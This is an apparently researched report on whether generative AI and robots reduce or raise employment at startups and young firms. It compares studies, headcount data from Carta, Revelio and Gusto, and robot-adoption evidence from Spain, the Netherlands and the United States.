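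Firms can also use AI in place of freelancers. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used data from his employer, the American business payments company Ramp, to follow firms that had bought work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT was released. By the second quarter of 2025, more than half were spending nothing on these marketplaces. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, each $1 drop in marketplace spending was associated with only $0.03 more spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In a group that had relied on them more moderately, the increase was $0.30.

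The two estimates differ tenfold, which is a reason for caution. The heaviest users were already spending unusually large amounts on the marketplaces in late 2021, so part of the later drop may have been a return to normal. The data also leave out any engineers that firms hired to build and maintain AI systems, which would make the true saving smaller. A firm that stops buying freelance work may also have dropped the project or given it to an employee. Esposito and Zhang cite a 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork that found businesses still paying people for tasks AI could perform. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer.

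### When AI leads a startup to hire

Startups often have more work than they can find people to do. Suppose an engineer costs $150,000 a year and would bring in $120,000. The startup won't hire the engineer at that salary, but it will if AI tools raise the amount the engineer brings in to $180,000, even though AI now does part of the job. The startup will keep hiring as long as it has enough useful projects left to make the next engineer worth the salary.

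AI's effect on a startup's headcount depends on which parts of a job it takes over. Gupta and colleagues separated core tasks, which are the main purpose of an occupation, from supplemental ones, such as the paperwork around it. They estimated that a startup fully exposed to AI through core tasks alone would lose about 14% of its staff, while one fully exposed through supplemental tasks alone would gain about 19%. Both are extreme cases, since the average startup in the data had about 31% of its tasks exposed. The difference is what one would expect if AI replaces a programmer whose job is writing routine code but frees a salesperson from writing up meetings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between AI directly replacing labor in a task and labor moving to other work. Such moves should be easier in a startup,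 where few people have a fixed job description.

Automation can also lead a firm to hire by helping it grow faster. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched Ramp's payment records to online work profiles for 21,559 American firms of all ages. The third of adopters that spent most on AI per employee had about 10% more staff over the two years after adoption than similar firms that had not yet adopted AI. The other adopters showed no clear change. These results count against the idea that heavy use of AI must shrink a firm's staff, but adopters were already growing faster than other firms. The study also ranks adopters by their AI spending in the first three months divided by their number of employees just before adoption, so a firm that is hiring quickly and buying subscriptions for its recruits can look like a heavy user because it is growing.

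Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) avoid that problem in *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 high-growth startups from around the world. All of them received AI credits and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended ordinary workshops on entrepreneurship. Compared with the rest, the group that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Its demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower, and its demand for labor was the same.

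If those startups employed as many people as the others, they used about half as much labor per dollar of revenue. Substitution and scale would have roughly canceled out, leaving employment about the same while sales nearly doubled. But both groups had AI, so the experiment measures the effect of knowing where to use it, and both could have needed fewer people than they would have without it. The largest revenue gains also went to the top tenth of firms. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue during the ten-week program without hiring any technical staff. Ten weeks is a short time to see whether extra sales lead to extra hiring.

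Growth creates few jobs if the product does the work. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) studied American venture-backed startups and companies from Y Combinator, a program that funds and advises new firms. They found that AI-native companies had smaller teams than comparable startups. They distinguish AI that changes how employees work from AI that is part of what the company sells, and identify the second as a primary way for startups to expand knowledge work without large teams. A consultancy whose analysts write reports with a chatbot still needs more analysts as it wins clients, while a company that sells report-writing software mostly needs more computing power. The formula for labor per unit works reasonably well for the consultancy, but it overstates how many people the software company will hire as sales grow.

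Even before generative AI, some startups could grow without hiring many people. Chalmers and colleagues give the example of WhatsApp, which had 55 employees and over 450 million users when Facebook bought it in 2014. AI makes the same kind of growth possible in services that used to need a person for every few clients.

### The smallest viable business

A business is viable only if it has enough customers to cover its fixed costs. A software product for beekeepers, for example, might earn $200 a year per customer after running costs. If the founder needs two employees at $80,000 each to build and maintain it, the business breaks even at 800 customers. If one employee with $10,000 of AI tools can do the same work, it breaks even at 450. With 500 beekeepers willing to pay, the company is viable with one employee but not with two. The same tools that halve the staff of a company with 5,000 customers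 can therefore create a job in a market that was previously too small. Bena and colleagues identify another source of such jobs in products that were impossible before generative AI, such as conversational interfaces.

Evidence from China suggests that AI lowers the minimum size of a new firm. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, compared small areas within the same city and found that, after ChatGPT's release, new firms in areas with a history of AI patents had less capital, fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams. Repeat founders also started smaller companies than they had before, so the entry of less ambitious founders doesn't fully explain the change. The study is weaker evidence that new firms need fewer staff than that they need less money and fewer partners, because founders and shareholders are not the same as employees.

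Automation may also reduce the number of people needed to launch a product more than the number needed to make it successful. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, examined 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new digital products. After ChatGPT's release, launches by individuals grew much faster than launches by teams, especially in categories such as financial technology where teams had been the norm. Yet teams took a growing share of the top rankings. Larger teams may be better at gathering votes, and many launches never become companies. Even so, the results suggest that a founder who can launch alone may still need to hire people later to compete with the best products.

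### The cloud-computing comparison

Startups went through a similar change in 2006, when Amazon began renting out computing power and storage in small amounts. Until then, a company that wanted to run a large website had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone would visit. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) compared American venture-backed startups in the industries that benefited most, such as online retail and social networks, with those in other industries. In the industries that benefited, the first funding round shrank by 20% on average. Among startups that survived at least three years, however, the total raised didn't change.

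Cloud computing made it cheaper to test an idea, but not to run a large company. Renting computers costs more per unit than owning them, and Dropbox, which had stored its customers' files on Amazon's machines since its early years, moved to its own once it was big enough. Because testing was cheaper, venture capitalists nearly doubled the number of new startups they backed each year in the affected industries, gave them less attention and abandoned more of them. The additional startups tended to have younger, less experienced founders and were more likely to fail, but those that raised a second round had larger increases in value.

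In a company's first months, AI helps in much the same way as the cloud. A founder who uses AI to build a prototype can put off hiring an engineer until there is some sign of demand, just as an earlier founder could put off buying servers by renting them. But Gupta and colleagues point out that the cloud reduced fixed spending on equipment, whereas generative AI also reduces the cost of labor throughout a firm's life. For example, AI can still lower the cost of answering each support request when a company has a million customers.

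The cloud study also suggests a way to tell whether AI mainly delays hiring or permanently lowers the labor needed per unit of output. If it mainly delays hiring, startups that survive three years or more should end up with about as many employees as earlier survivors had at the same level of sales. If it permanently lowers labor needs, they will have fewer employees at that level of sales, and their total employment will depend on how much more they sell.

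## What have robots done to employment in young firms?

A startup can cancel a subscription to AI software after a month, but it usually has to pay for a robot, its installation and its programming before the robot makes anything. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) cites a 2013 estimate that these costs can reach $50,000 to $100,000. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that integration, the work of fitting a robot into a production line, can cost up to four times as much as the equipment.

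If a robot arm costs $25,000 and integration costs $75,000, a system that lasts five years costs $20,000 a year. If the robot saves 50 cents of labor on each part, the firm has to make 40,000 parts a year to break even. A startup making 10,000 parts a year would spend $2 a part on the robot to save 50 cents of labor.

A startup risks losing most of the money it spends on a robot. If it closes or redesigns its product after two years, it can sell the robot arm but not the programming. Many startups close within five years, so a robot that takes five years to pay for itself is riskier for a new firm than for an established one.

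### Which firms use robots

The best American figures on robot use by firm age and size come from a Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 firms, covering the technology they used from 2016 to 2018. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues found that 2.0% of employer firms used robots, but those firms employed 15.7% of workers. In manufacturing, 8.7% of firms used robots, and they employed 45.1% of the sector's workers.

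Robot use was much more closely related to a firm's size than to its age. Among otherwise similar firms, the largest 1% in each industry were 4.4 percentage points more likely to use robots than firms in the bottom half by size. The youngest tenth were 0.7 points more likely to use them than firms between the 75th and 95th percentiles of age. The researchers suggest that young firms have less to reorganize, an advantage they also have with AI. Dillon reports that in factory data for 2018 alone, robot use was also more closely related to a plant's size than to its age.

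Young firms are more likely to use robots only when compared with older firms of the same size, and most startups are small. Moving from the bottom half of an industry by size to the next quarter also adds 0.7 points to the likelihood of using robots. A very young firm in the bottom half is therefore about as likely to use them as a much older firm in the next quarter.

Half of the surveyed firms without robots said that robots didn't apply to their business, while 7% said robots were too expensive and 1% said they lacked access to capital. A new consultancy, for example, has little use for a robot at any price. Some firms may have answered "not applicable" without working out the cost, but affordability probably matters mainly to the minority of startups that make or move physical goods.

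The survey also asked firms that used robots how the robots had affected their employment. Weighted by number of employees, 14% reported an increase, 14% reported a decrease, and the rest reported no change. These are the firms' own judgments, and some may have been reluctant to tell the government that they had replaced people.

### Adopters and their competitors

European studies have measured the effect on jobs more directly. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) used an annual survey of Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Its sample was 4,446 firms that had no robots when they entered the survey, 644 of which later adopted them. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt robots, so a simple comparison would have attributed to robots advantages that these firms already had. The study therefore used difference-in-differences, giving more weight to non-adopters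 that had resembled the adopters before adoption.

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen identified robot adopters in the Netherlands from import records and linked them to data on output and hours worked. The two studies reached similar results:

| | Spain, 1990–2016 | Netherlands, 2009–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted robots | 644 of 4,446 | 218 of 46,914 |
| Adopters' output | +20% to +25% within four years | +15% |
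| Adopters' employment | About +10% | +4% (hours worked) |
| Effect on non-adopters | 10% fewer jobs if robot users' share of industry sales rises from zero to half | 6% fewer hours for a one-standard-deviation rise in competitors' robot use |

In both countries, firms that adopted robots needed less labor per unit of output. If a Spanish firm's output rose by 25% and its employment by 10%, its labor per unit fell by 12%. The firm still added workers because the growth in output outweighed that saving.

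Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found the same pattern in France. According to Koch and colleagues' summary, French firms that adopted robots became more productive and employed more people, although production workers made up a smaller share of their staff, and the extra jobs came at the expense of competitors. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen say their estimates for Dutch adopters are very similar in size to the French ones.

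These percentages are gaps between adopters and other firms, so they can include losses at competitors. A factory that keeps its 100 employees while a rival of the same size shrinks to 90 would appear to have grown by 11%. The Dutch team checked for this problem and reports that its results held up. Strong demand can also explain some of the hiring, since a firm with a full order book may hire people and buy robots at the same time.

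Even if the gains are real, they may be small for the industry as a whole. Dutch firms that adopted robots employed 6.8% of the workers in the sample. A 4.3% increase at those firms adds about 0.3% to total employment, and a 0.3% loss across all the other firms would cancel it.

The estimated 10% loss at Spanish competitors is uncertain because it depends on how robot use is measured. Koch and colleagues based it on the share of industry sales that goes to robot-using firms. When they used the number of robots in each industry instead, the estimated effect on non-adopters was still negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Adopters still did better than non-adopters on that measure. The Dutch result is stronger because the researchers used earlier robot adoption in South Korea and Taiwan to isolate changes that didn't originate with Dutch firms.

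### New firms without robots

By 2014, 32% of the furniture makers in the Spanish survey used robots, against about 3% of leather and footwear firms. A new furniture maker without robots is therefore more likely than a new shoemaker to compete with firms that need less labor for each product. In Koch and colleagues' model, robots raise the productivity a firm needs to survive. If the model is right, some new furniture makers will close sooner, and some people will decide not to start one. But the researchers found only weak evidence that firms that didn't adopt robots closed more often, and closures at existing firms don't show how many people decided against founding one.

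New firms may also have to pay more for the workers they hire. In the Netherlands, a one-standard-deviation rise in competitors' robot use led firms without robots to pay about 3% more per hour to workers whose tasks robots couldn't easily take over. Wages rose because robot users were hiring more of these workers. A startup that can't afford a robot may therefore lose sales to robot users while paying more for technicians and managers.

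None of this evidence directly measures jobs at startups. The Spanish survey only sampled firms with at least ten employees, so it missed most new businesses in their first years, and both the Spanish and the Dutch estimates are averages over firms of all ages. Young firms that don't adopt robots may suffer more than old ones, since they have less cash to survive a drop in sales. They could also suffer less, because a new firm can choose a product that robots make badly.

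Startup formation may also affect robot use. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues suggest that the long decline in startup formation helped keep American robot use low, because new firms often spread new technology. If so, a correlation between robot use and startup formation wouldn't show that robots had discouraged founders.

New firms outside manufacturing could gain from robots. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen review research finding that robots reduced manufacturing employment in Germany, but that growth in other local industries made up for the loss. Some of the new jobs may have been at startups. Similar research found a net loss in the United States. Koch and colleagues cite an estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the local population with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points.

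### AI in factories

Manufacturers use AI as well as robots to automate factories. It inspects products, forecasts sales and predicts when machines will fail. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that about 23% of American plants used some form of AI by 2021. They describe its effects as a J-curve, in which performance falls at first and later rises above its starting point.

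The size of the early fall depends heavily on the method. Across about 28,500 plants, those whose AI use was one standard deviation higher were 1.3% less productive, after adjusting for size, equipment, management and other characteristics. The researchers then tried to isolate cause and effect by comparing plants that were more likely to adopt AI, because a lack of expertise wasn't holding them back, with those that were less likely to. That method gave a 44% loss of productivity and about 43% fewer employees. These figures describe the roughly 3% of plants whose decision depended on having the expertise. They would be wrong if such expertise affects performance in some other way, though the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

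Older plants accounted for most of the lost productivity and jobs. At plants less than 25 years old, the estimated changes in productivity and employment were too small and imprecise to distinguish from zero. The extra loss of productivity at older plants was clear, but the extra loss of jobs was only marginally significant. The likely reason is that AI disrupted established routines that had worked well, and new factories have few of these. Older plants that adopted AI stopped practices such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping such practices explains about half of the productivity loss.

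The later recovery appears in a second dataset of about 55,000 manufacturing firms. Employment growth from 2017 to 2021 was about 0.8 percentage points higher at firms that used AI one standard deviation more intensively in 2017, while employment in the sector fell by 1.5%. The comparison leaves out firms that closed before 2021, so if the early losses drove some AI users out of business, it overstates how well AI users did overall.

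The same data give a rough idea of how the effect changed with age. Between 2012 and 2017, the estimated change in value added from one standard deviation more AI use was

0.079 − 0.0307 × ln(age of the firm)

where 0.01 is about 1%. For a five-year-old firm this gives a gain of about 3%, and for a 25-year-old firm a loss of about 2%. The effect crosses zero at around 13 years. But a firm had to exist in both 2012 and 2017 to be in the comparison, so the data contain almost nothing about firms under five. The age comparison for the later recovery covers sales and productivity, not jobs.

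In McElheran and colleagues' study, younger manufacturers did better than older ones, and firms trying to enter new markets had smaller early losses. This evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that growth-oriented startups benefited disproportionately. When some of a company's plants used AI, its other plants became more productive too, which gave large companies an advantage that a startup with one factory can't match.

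An earlier study by McElheran and others, whose sample included 75,000 startups, found that startups using AI in 2017 were more likely to have strategies aimed at growth. In the survey it drew on, 5.8% of all American employer firms used AI. The following year's survey, which used different definitions, found 3.2%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they cover tools such as machine vision and voice recognition, and a startup using those in 2017 was more unusual than one with a chatbot subscription is in 2026.

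### Renting instead of buying

Robots have spread to smaller firms. Among Spanish manufacturers with up to 200 employees, the share using them rose from less than 5% in 1990 to almost 20% in 2014. In the United States, Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues found that the difference in size between firms that used robots and firms that didn't was smaller among newer firms, presumably because the technology had become more standardized and cheaper to integrate.

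Cheaper robots alone would help startups less than one might expect. In the example at the start of this section, halving the price of the arm lowers the break-even point only from 40,000 parts a year to 35,000, because integration makes up most of the cost. Renting the arm for 10 cents a part, while still paying for integration, lowers it from 40,000 to 37,500.

Rental makes a difference when the supplier also pays for integration. If the supplier charges 40 cents a part to cover all costs, including integration, the startup saves 10 cents on each part however few it makes, and can stop paying if the product fails. The supplier then takes the risk that the startup will close, so it will prefer tasks that are much the same everywhere, such as stacking boxes on pallets, to work specific to one startup's product.

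The effect on jobs would still depend on volume. At 10,000 parts a year, the robot replaces $5,000 of labor, or a few hours of someone's week. At 100,000 parts, it replaces $50,000 of labor, enough for the startup to put off hiring a production worker.

Some existing research methods would miss this change. The Dutch study identifies adopters by their imports, so it would count a rental company as the robot user and its customers as firms without robots. In the Spanish and American surveys, firms report what they use, which should include rented machines, but the American breakdown by age covers only 2016 to 2018. A newer survey with the same breakdown would show whether rental has since brought robots into more startups.

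## Are startups employing fewer people because of AI?

Generative AI could reduce staffing at far more young firms than robots have, because almost any startup can afford a chatbot and few can justify buying a robot. Teams at American venture-backed startups are 18% to 36% smaller than they were a few years ago, depending on the count. In the most detailed study of AI's own effect, it reduced headcount by about 3% at a typical startup founded before ChatGPT. AI probably caused some of the overall decline, but startups would have hired less after 2022 even without ChatGPT.

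### Three counts of startup staff

The best-known figures come from Carta, which makes software that startups use to track who owns their shares. Walker (2025), in *Startup Headcount Is in a Deep Freeze Across All Sectors*, compares startups that raised a Series A round, usually their first large investment from venture capitalists. Revelio Labs (2025), which compiles work histories from online profiles, has its own count for Series A technology startups. Bowen (2026), in *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, uses records from Gusto, which runs payrolls for small and medium-sized businesses, whether or not they have investors.

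| Data | What it covers | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (Carta) | Average full-time staff at Series A startups | 22 (2022) | 14 (2025) | −36% |
| Revelio Labs | Median staff at Series A technology startups | 57 (2020) | 47 (2025) | −18% |
| Bowen (Gusto) | Average staff 12 months after founding, two sectors | Founded in 2023 | Founded in 2024 | −6% |

Revelio's figure for the size of a Series A startup is more than three times Carta's, probably mostly because the two companies count different people as staff. According to *Is AI Actually Taking Startup Jobs Data From 2019 to 2024* (Walker, 2025), Carta includes only full-time employees who hold equity (shares or a right to buy them) on the day of the funding round. A part-time designer or an overseas support agent may hold no equity but can still name the startup as an employer on LinkedIn, and so may be included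 in Revelio's count. The gap is harder to explain because Carta uses averages and Revelio uses medians. A few very large startups pull an average up, so Carta's figure should be the higher one if both companies were counting the same people.

The size of the fall also depends on the starting year. Axios' *Startups are doing more with less (hiring)* (2024) reports that Series A startups averaged 17.6 employees in the first half of 2021 and 15.6 in the first half of 2024. If these figures are comparable with Carta's, teams grew during the funding boom, peaked in 2022, and were about 20% smaller in 2025 than in early 2021. They may not be, because Angel Capital Association's *Is AI Reducing Startup Hiring?* describes Carta's figure of 22 employees as the average for software startups alone, and gives 15 for 2024. With either 2024 figure, most of the fall since 2022 had happened by that year.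 Revelio's median even rose from 44 to 47 between 2024 and 2025, when AI tools were improving quickly.

Teams have also shrunk at older startups. Neville, Dowd and Steinfeld report in *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* (2026) that the average startup raising a Series D round had 131 employees in 2025, 29% below the 2023 peak. At Series B, the average dropped from 53 to 45.

Carta and Gusto count their own customers, and Revelio relies on people who keep an online profile, so none of them has a random sample. A startup normally raises only one Series A round, so Carta's figures of 22 and 14 describe different companies, and the drop doesn't show that any one startup cut its staff.

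### Money, investors and a changing mix

From 2019 through 2022, startups on Carta added a net 865,000 employees, or about 18,000 a month. From the start of 2023 to the spring of 2025 they added a net 31,000, or just over 1,000 a month. Walker attributes the start of the slump to the 2022 rise in interest rates, after which venture funding fell sharply and layoffs increased. Through 2023 and most of 2024, startups then concentrated on raising annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of customers' subscriptions) per employee. Walker suspects that AI has contributed only since mid-2024, and presents this as an opinion. *Is AI Taking Startup Jobs What the Data Actually Shows* (Walker, 2025), a later post, adds that ChatGPT's release had no visible effect on hiring at the time.

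A shortage of money can't fully explain the fall in hiring, because funding has recovered. *Startups Raised 70 Percent More Capital but Hired 23 Percent Less* (Walker, 2025) compares the second quarter of 2025 with the start of 2023, and its figures imply that startups were raising about 2.2 times as much for each person they hired. But early 2023 was a poor time to raise money, so the 70% increase starts from a low base, and the new money went to fewer companies. In July 2026 Carta described a boom with record valuations but a falling number of funding rounds. One startup with $100 million will probably hire fewer people than ten startups with $10 million each.

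Investors who judge a startup by its revenue per employee can hold down hiring whether or not the startup uses AI. But investor pressure and AI are hard to separate as causes, because AI gives investors a reason to expect more from each employee. An investor who believes that five engineers with AI can do the work of fifteen is more likely to object to hiring a sixth than an investor in 2019 was. Carta's *Why startup headcounts are getting smaller* lists efficiency, lean hiring and AI together as ways for startups to make their money last, and finds the largest changes in consumer and financial technology companies.

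The mix of startups has changed too. *AI-Native Firms*, by Kim and Koning, estimates that AI-native companies have 25% fewer employees than other startups of the same industry and age, with comparable valuations. If AI-native companies went from none to 40% of the startups raising money, the average team would shrink by 10% even if no other startup lost an employee. The 40% is a generous assumption, since in Neville and colleagues' figures for 2025 it is AI companies' share of the money invested, and a few huge rounds can account for much of that. The smaller average would still be an effect of AI, but it would come from what new companies sell, so looking for layoffs at existing startups wouldn't reveal it.

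Gusto's figures avoid some of these problems because they include firms that never raise venture capital. Bowen found the 6% difference in information and professional services, but no clear difference in other industries. Firms in the San Francisco Bay Area were 16% smaller and those in other large technology hubs about 10% smaller, while average sizes outside the hubs hardly changed. AI could explain this pattern, since people in these places and industries took it up early, but so could a slump in technology hiring, which would affect the same places and industries.

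Bowen regards the 6% difference as a minimum, because borrowing was getting cheaper and firms founded in 2024 should have found it easier to hire. That argument is weak because, by Bowen's dates, interest rates peaked in August 2023 and began to fall only in late 2024, so many of the 2024 firms opened when rates were still near their peak. The study also compares only two years of new firms, too few to show whether a 6% difference is unusual.

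### Comparing startups by exposure

Gupta and colleagues deal with these problems by comparing startups that faced the same slump but did different kinds of work. They drew their 94,789 startups from Crunchbase and PitchBook, a similar database, and matched them to Revelio's work histories. For each startup, they averaged the exposure scores of the occupations its staff held between September and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, so later hiring and firing can't affect the result.

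They then followed headcounts from July 2021 to August 2025. Their main estimate compares each startup with others in the same industry and state in the same quarter, using 686 industry categories, and allows for differences in founding year, size and earlier growth. It gives the following change in employment after ChatGPT's release, relative to a startup with no exposure:

change in employment = e^(−0.078 × exposure) − 1

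For a startup with every task exposed to AI, the loss of employment is 7.5%. But four-fifths of startups had exposure scores between 0.25 and 0.50, and by the formula, employment differs by only about 2% between those two scores. At the median score of 0.405, the loss is 3.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 4.5%. The average startup had 11 employees, so this is roughly one job for every three startups.

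The loss is relative to other startups. In an average quarter, these companies hired new staff equal to about 7% of their workforce and lost about 6%, so many of the exposed ones were still growing, but more slowly than they otherwise would have.

Gupta and colleagues are inconsistent about how exposed a typical startup is. Their text gives a mean and median of 31%, but their summary table gives a mean of 39% and a median of 41%, which matches the 0.405 behind the 3.1% estimate. The 31% may be left over from a version that counted only core tasks, since the median for those is 0.305. The choice of figure, and of exposure measure, changes the estimate for a typical startup somewhat:

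| Exposure measure | Typical score | Implied change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, median in the summary table | 0.405 | −3.1% |
| All tasks, figure in the text | 0.31 | −2.4% |
| Core tasks only | 0.305 | −2.6% |
| Index of how well Microsoft's Copilot suits each job | 0.237 | −5.5% |

Gupta and colleagues found a smaller effect when they simply split the startups into two halves by exposure. Employment in the more exposed half fell 0.57% relative to the other half, and the result was significant only at the 10% level. If exposure scores roughly follow a bell curve, the two halves differ by about 0.18 in average exposure, and the formula would predict a gap of around 1.4%. Much of the measured effect may therefore come from startups with unusually high or low scores. Employment fell more at exposed startups on every measure, but the 3% estimate is more likely to be too high than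 its narrow confidence interval suggests.

### Who left, and where they went

The loss came mostly from more departures rather than weaker hiring. Before ChatGPT, 5.75% of staff left in an average quarter. That rate then rose by 1.4 percentage points, or 25%, at a fully exposed startup. At a startup with median exposure, the increase would be about 10%.

Employment fell more among junior staff. The share of staff at manager level or above rose by 1.8 percentage points at a fully exposed startup, from about 59%. By these estimates, a company with 100 employees would go from 59 managers and more senior staff to about 56, and from 41 other employees to about 36, a proportional loss more than twice as large. This calculation is rough because the estimated change in share gives small and large startups equal weight. Median time in the current job rose by nearly two months. Gupta and colleagues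 also had a language model rate job titles by how much hands-on work they involve, such as coding or design, and the average rating fell by 2%.

Kim and Koning found that the shares of managers and entry-level workers were both about 15% lower at new AI-native companies than at comparable startups, and the share of engineers was 13% higher. An established startup that loses junior staff is left with a larger proportion of managers, but a new company with a small team may not need many.

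Many of those who left had trouble finding another job. For every 100 extra departures at a fully exposed startup, the estimates imply that about 72 people went at least a month without a new job and 46 went at least six months. About 19 went a full year, although that figure is not clearly different from zero. In *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, an article from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where three of the four researchers work, Qian says that about half were unemployed for "up to six months". This understates how long they were out of work, because the study's estimate is for at least six months.

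Those who did find work often took lower-paid jobs. Departures to lower-paid jobs rose by an amount equal to 21% of the normal departure rate, while departures to better-paid ones hardly changed. More people moved into occupations less exposed to AI, and fewer moved into more exposed ones. There was little sign that leavers founded their own companies. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the extra departures were involuntary, which is plausible, but online profiles don't record whether someone resigned. Revelio predicted the pay figures from job title, seniority, employer and location, so they don't reflect unusually good or bad salaries that individuals negotiated.

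### Founders and tasks

At a startup fully exposed to AI, employment fell by 19% if a founder had a computer science degree and by 5% if none did. It fell by 14% if a founder had previously worked in a coding job and by 3% if none had, though the 3% fall is not clearly different from zero. Having founded a company before made no clear difference. Founders who can program are better able to use AI, so the result supports the idea that AI caused the cuts. That support would be weaker if these founders also tended to run startups that were cutting staff for other reasons.

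Comparing types of task provides a better test. A general slump in office work should have reduced employment at startups exposed to AI through either core or supplemental tasks, but Gupta and colleagues found a loss only from exposure through core tasks. The estimated 19% gain for supplemental tasks is very uncertain, with a 95% range from a loss of about 3% to a gain of 45%, but the difference between the two kinds of exposure is statistically significant.

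Job advertisements give some direct evidence that exposed startups were using AI. The share of advertisements mentioning generative AI terms, such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering", rose by 1.4 percentage points more at a fully exposed startup than at an unexposed one, compared with an average share of about 1% across the whole period. Exposed startups were looking for people who could work with AI while other employees were leaving.

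### Output and funding

If AI was doing some of the work, output should not have fallen much as staff left. Gupta and colleagues tested this by measuring contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Contributions rose by 64% at a fully exposed startup, and contributions per active contributor rose by 75%. However, they could match only a fifth of the startups to GitHub accounts, and AI can produce a lot of code without improving a product.

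Sales are a better measure of whether customers got more. A fully exposed startup became 25% more likely to rank in the top fifth by sales and 20% more likely to do so by sales per employee. Fewer than half of the startups appeared in the sales data, and at least half of the yearly records had sales of zero or near zero. These results therefore concern a minority of companies that were already selling something.

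Exposed startups also raised more money. The chance of receiving venture capital in a given quarter rose by 21% for a fully exposed startup, and the total raised was about 50% higher, although the second estimate is imprecise. Investors may have rewarded the startups' greater efficiency, or they may have been keen on anything related to AI, which exposed startups were well placed to add to their products. Gupta and colleagues found that the job losses remained when they excluded startups that described themselves in AI terms, but they didn't report the same check for funding.

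All these results concern startups that existed before ChatGPT. Gupta and colleagues found that new startups offset most of the lost jobs in more exposed markets, and that investors were spreading their money over more companies.

### Startups and older firms

Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis for 464,877 American firms of all ages with staff on LinkedIn to see whether startups were unusual. Full exposure was associated with a staff loss of about 12% at firms one to five years old, 4% at those aged six to ten and 2% at those aged 11 to 25. Firms over 25 years old gained about 1%, though those with more than 1,000 employees lost about 3%. The largest estimated loss, around a fifth, was at young firms with 51 to 1,000 employees. These firms had more staff to lose than new startups and fewer settled routines than old companies.

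McElheran and colleagues found the reverse in factories, where early losses from AI fell mainly on older plants with established routines. The two results can both be true, because AI could take over desk work at young software and service companies. Young firms also change their staffing more readily for almost any reason, including a shortage of money, so a larger response at young firms isn't by itself evidence that AI caused it.

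### How much of the effect is really AI?

Exposed startups were already losing staff relative to others between December 2022 and February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release on November 30. For ChatGPT to be the cause, founders would have had to try it, trust it with real work and part with an employee in that time. According to Bowen, only 23% of small businesses reported using generative AI in 2023, although technology startups surely adopted it faster than most.

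Something else may therefore have started the decline. Money was tight that winter, and startups that needed to save it may have first cut programmers, marketers and analysts working on future products. These are also among the jobs most exposed to AI. Comparing startups within the same industry doesn't rule this out, because two software companies can have very different proportions of programmers and salespeople.

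Gupta and colleagues found that employment at startups more and less exposed to AI moved together in the five quarters before ChatGPT's release. The estimated employment loss at a fully exposed startup stayed between 6% and 8% when they excluded, in turn, technology occupations, technology industries, California and New York, and every startup that already had venture capital. The last test matters most because startups without venture investors depended less on venture funding, which had become scarce. Controlling for remote work, work that could move abroad and technology jobs reduces the estimated loss to about 5%.

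The gap then kept widening through 2023 and afterward, as AI tools improved and spread. A one-time cut in the winter of 2022 would explain why the decline began better than why it deepened. Most likely, the funding slump contributed to the decline in the first few months and AI contributed more after that, but nobody has measured how much each mattered.

Research on workers has a similar problem. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records to show that employment of young workers has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. The latest revision reports that some of the differences in employment began before generative AI and that they shrink after accounting for education. The researchers now describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of cause and effect.

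Using online profiles adds some uncertainty. People who lose a job may leave it on their profile until they find another, so some departures would be missed or recorded late. Someone with no new job listed may be freelancing or studying, which would make unemployment look longer than it was. These errors matter most if they are more common among people in exposed jobs, and office workers may well update their profiles more carefully than others. Gupta and colleagues also don't separate jobs lost when startups closed from cuts at startups that stayed open.

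Neville and colleagues report from Carta's data that departures have fallen since ChatGPT's release, while the study by Gupta and colleagues found that departures from exposed startups rose. These findings can both be right, because departures may have fallen at all startups but fallen less at exposed ones. Carta's data would then show a fall, and the study's difference-in-differences method would show a relative rise. Carta's fall in headcount came from weak hiring at startups generally. The study's method leaves that out, along with any effect of AI that all startups share, so its 3% doesn't mean that AI caused one-twelfth of Carta's 36%.

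The study's data also end in August 2025. *Redesigning Workflows for AI* (Nielsen, 2026) argues that AI became good enough to be the main way of writing software in the last week of 2025. If that is roughly right, the estimates describe startups using much less capable tools than today's.

### A randomized trial with 515 startups

*Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment in which randomly selected startups studied how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. By the end, those startups had found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, compared with 6.1 for the rest, according to Nielsen. They completed 12% more tasks, with almost all of the increase in internal work such as building products and writing code, and were 18% more likely to have paying customers. They earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest, while their demand for outside capital was lower and their demand for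 labor was the same.

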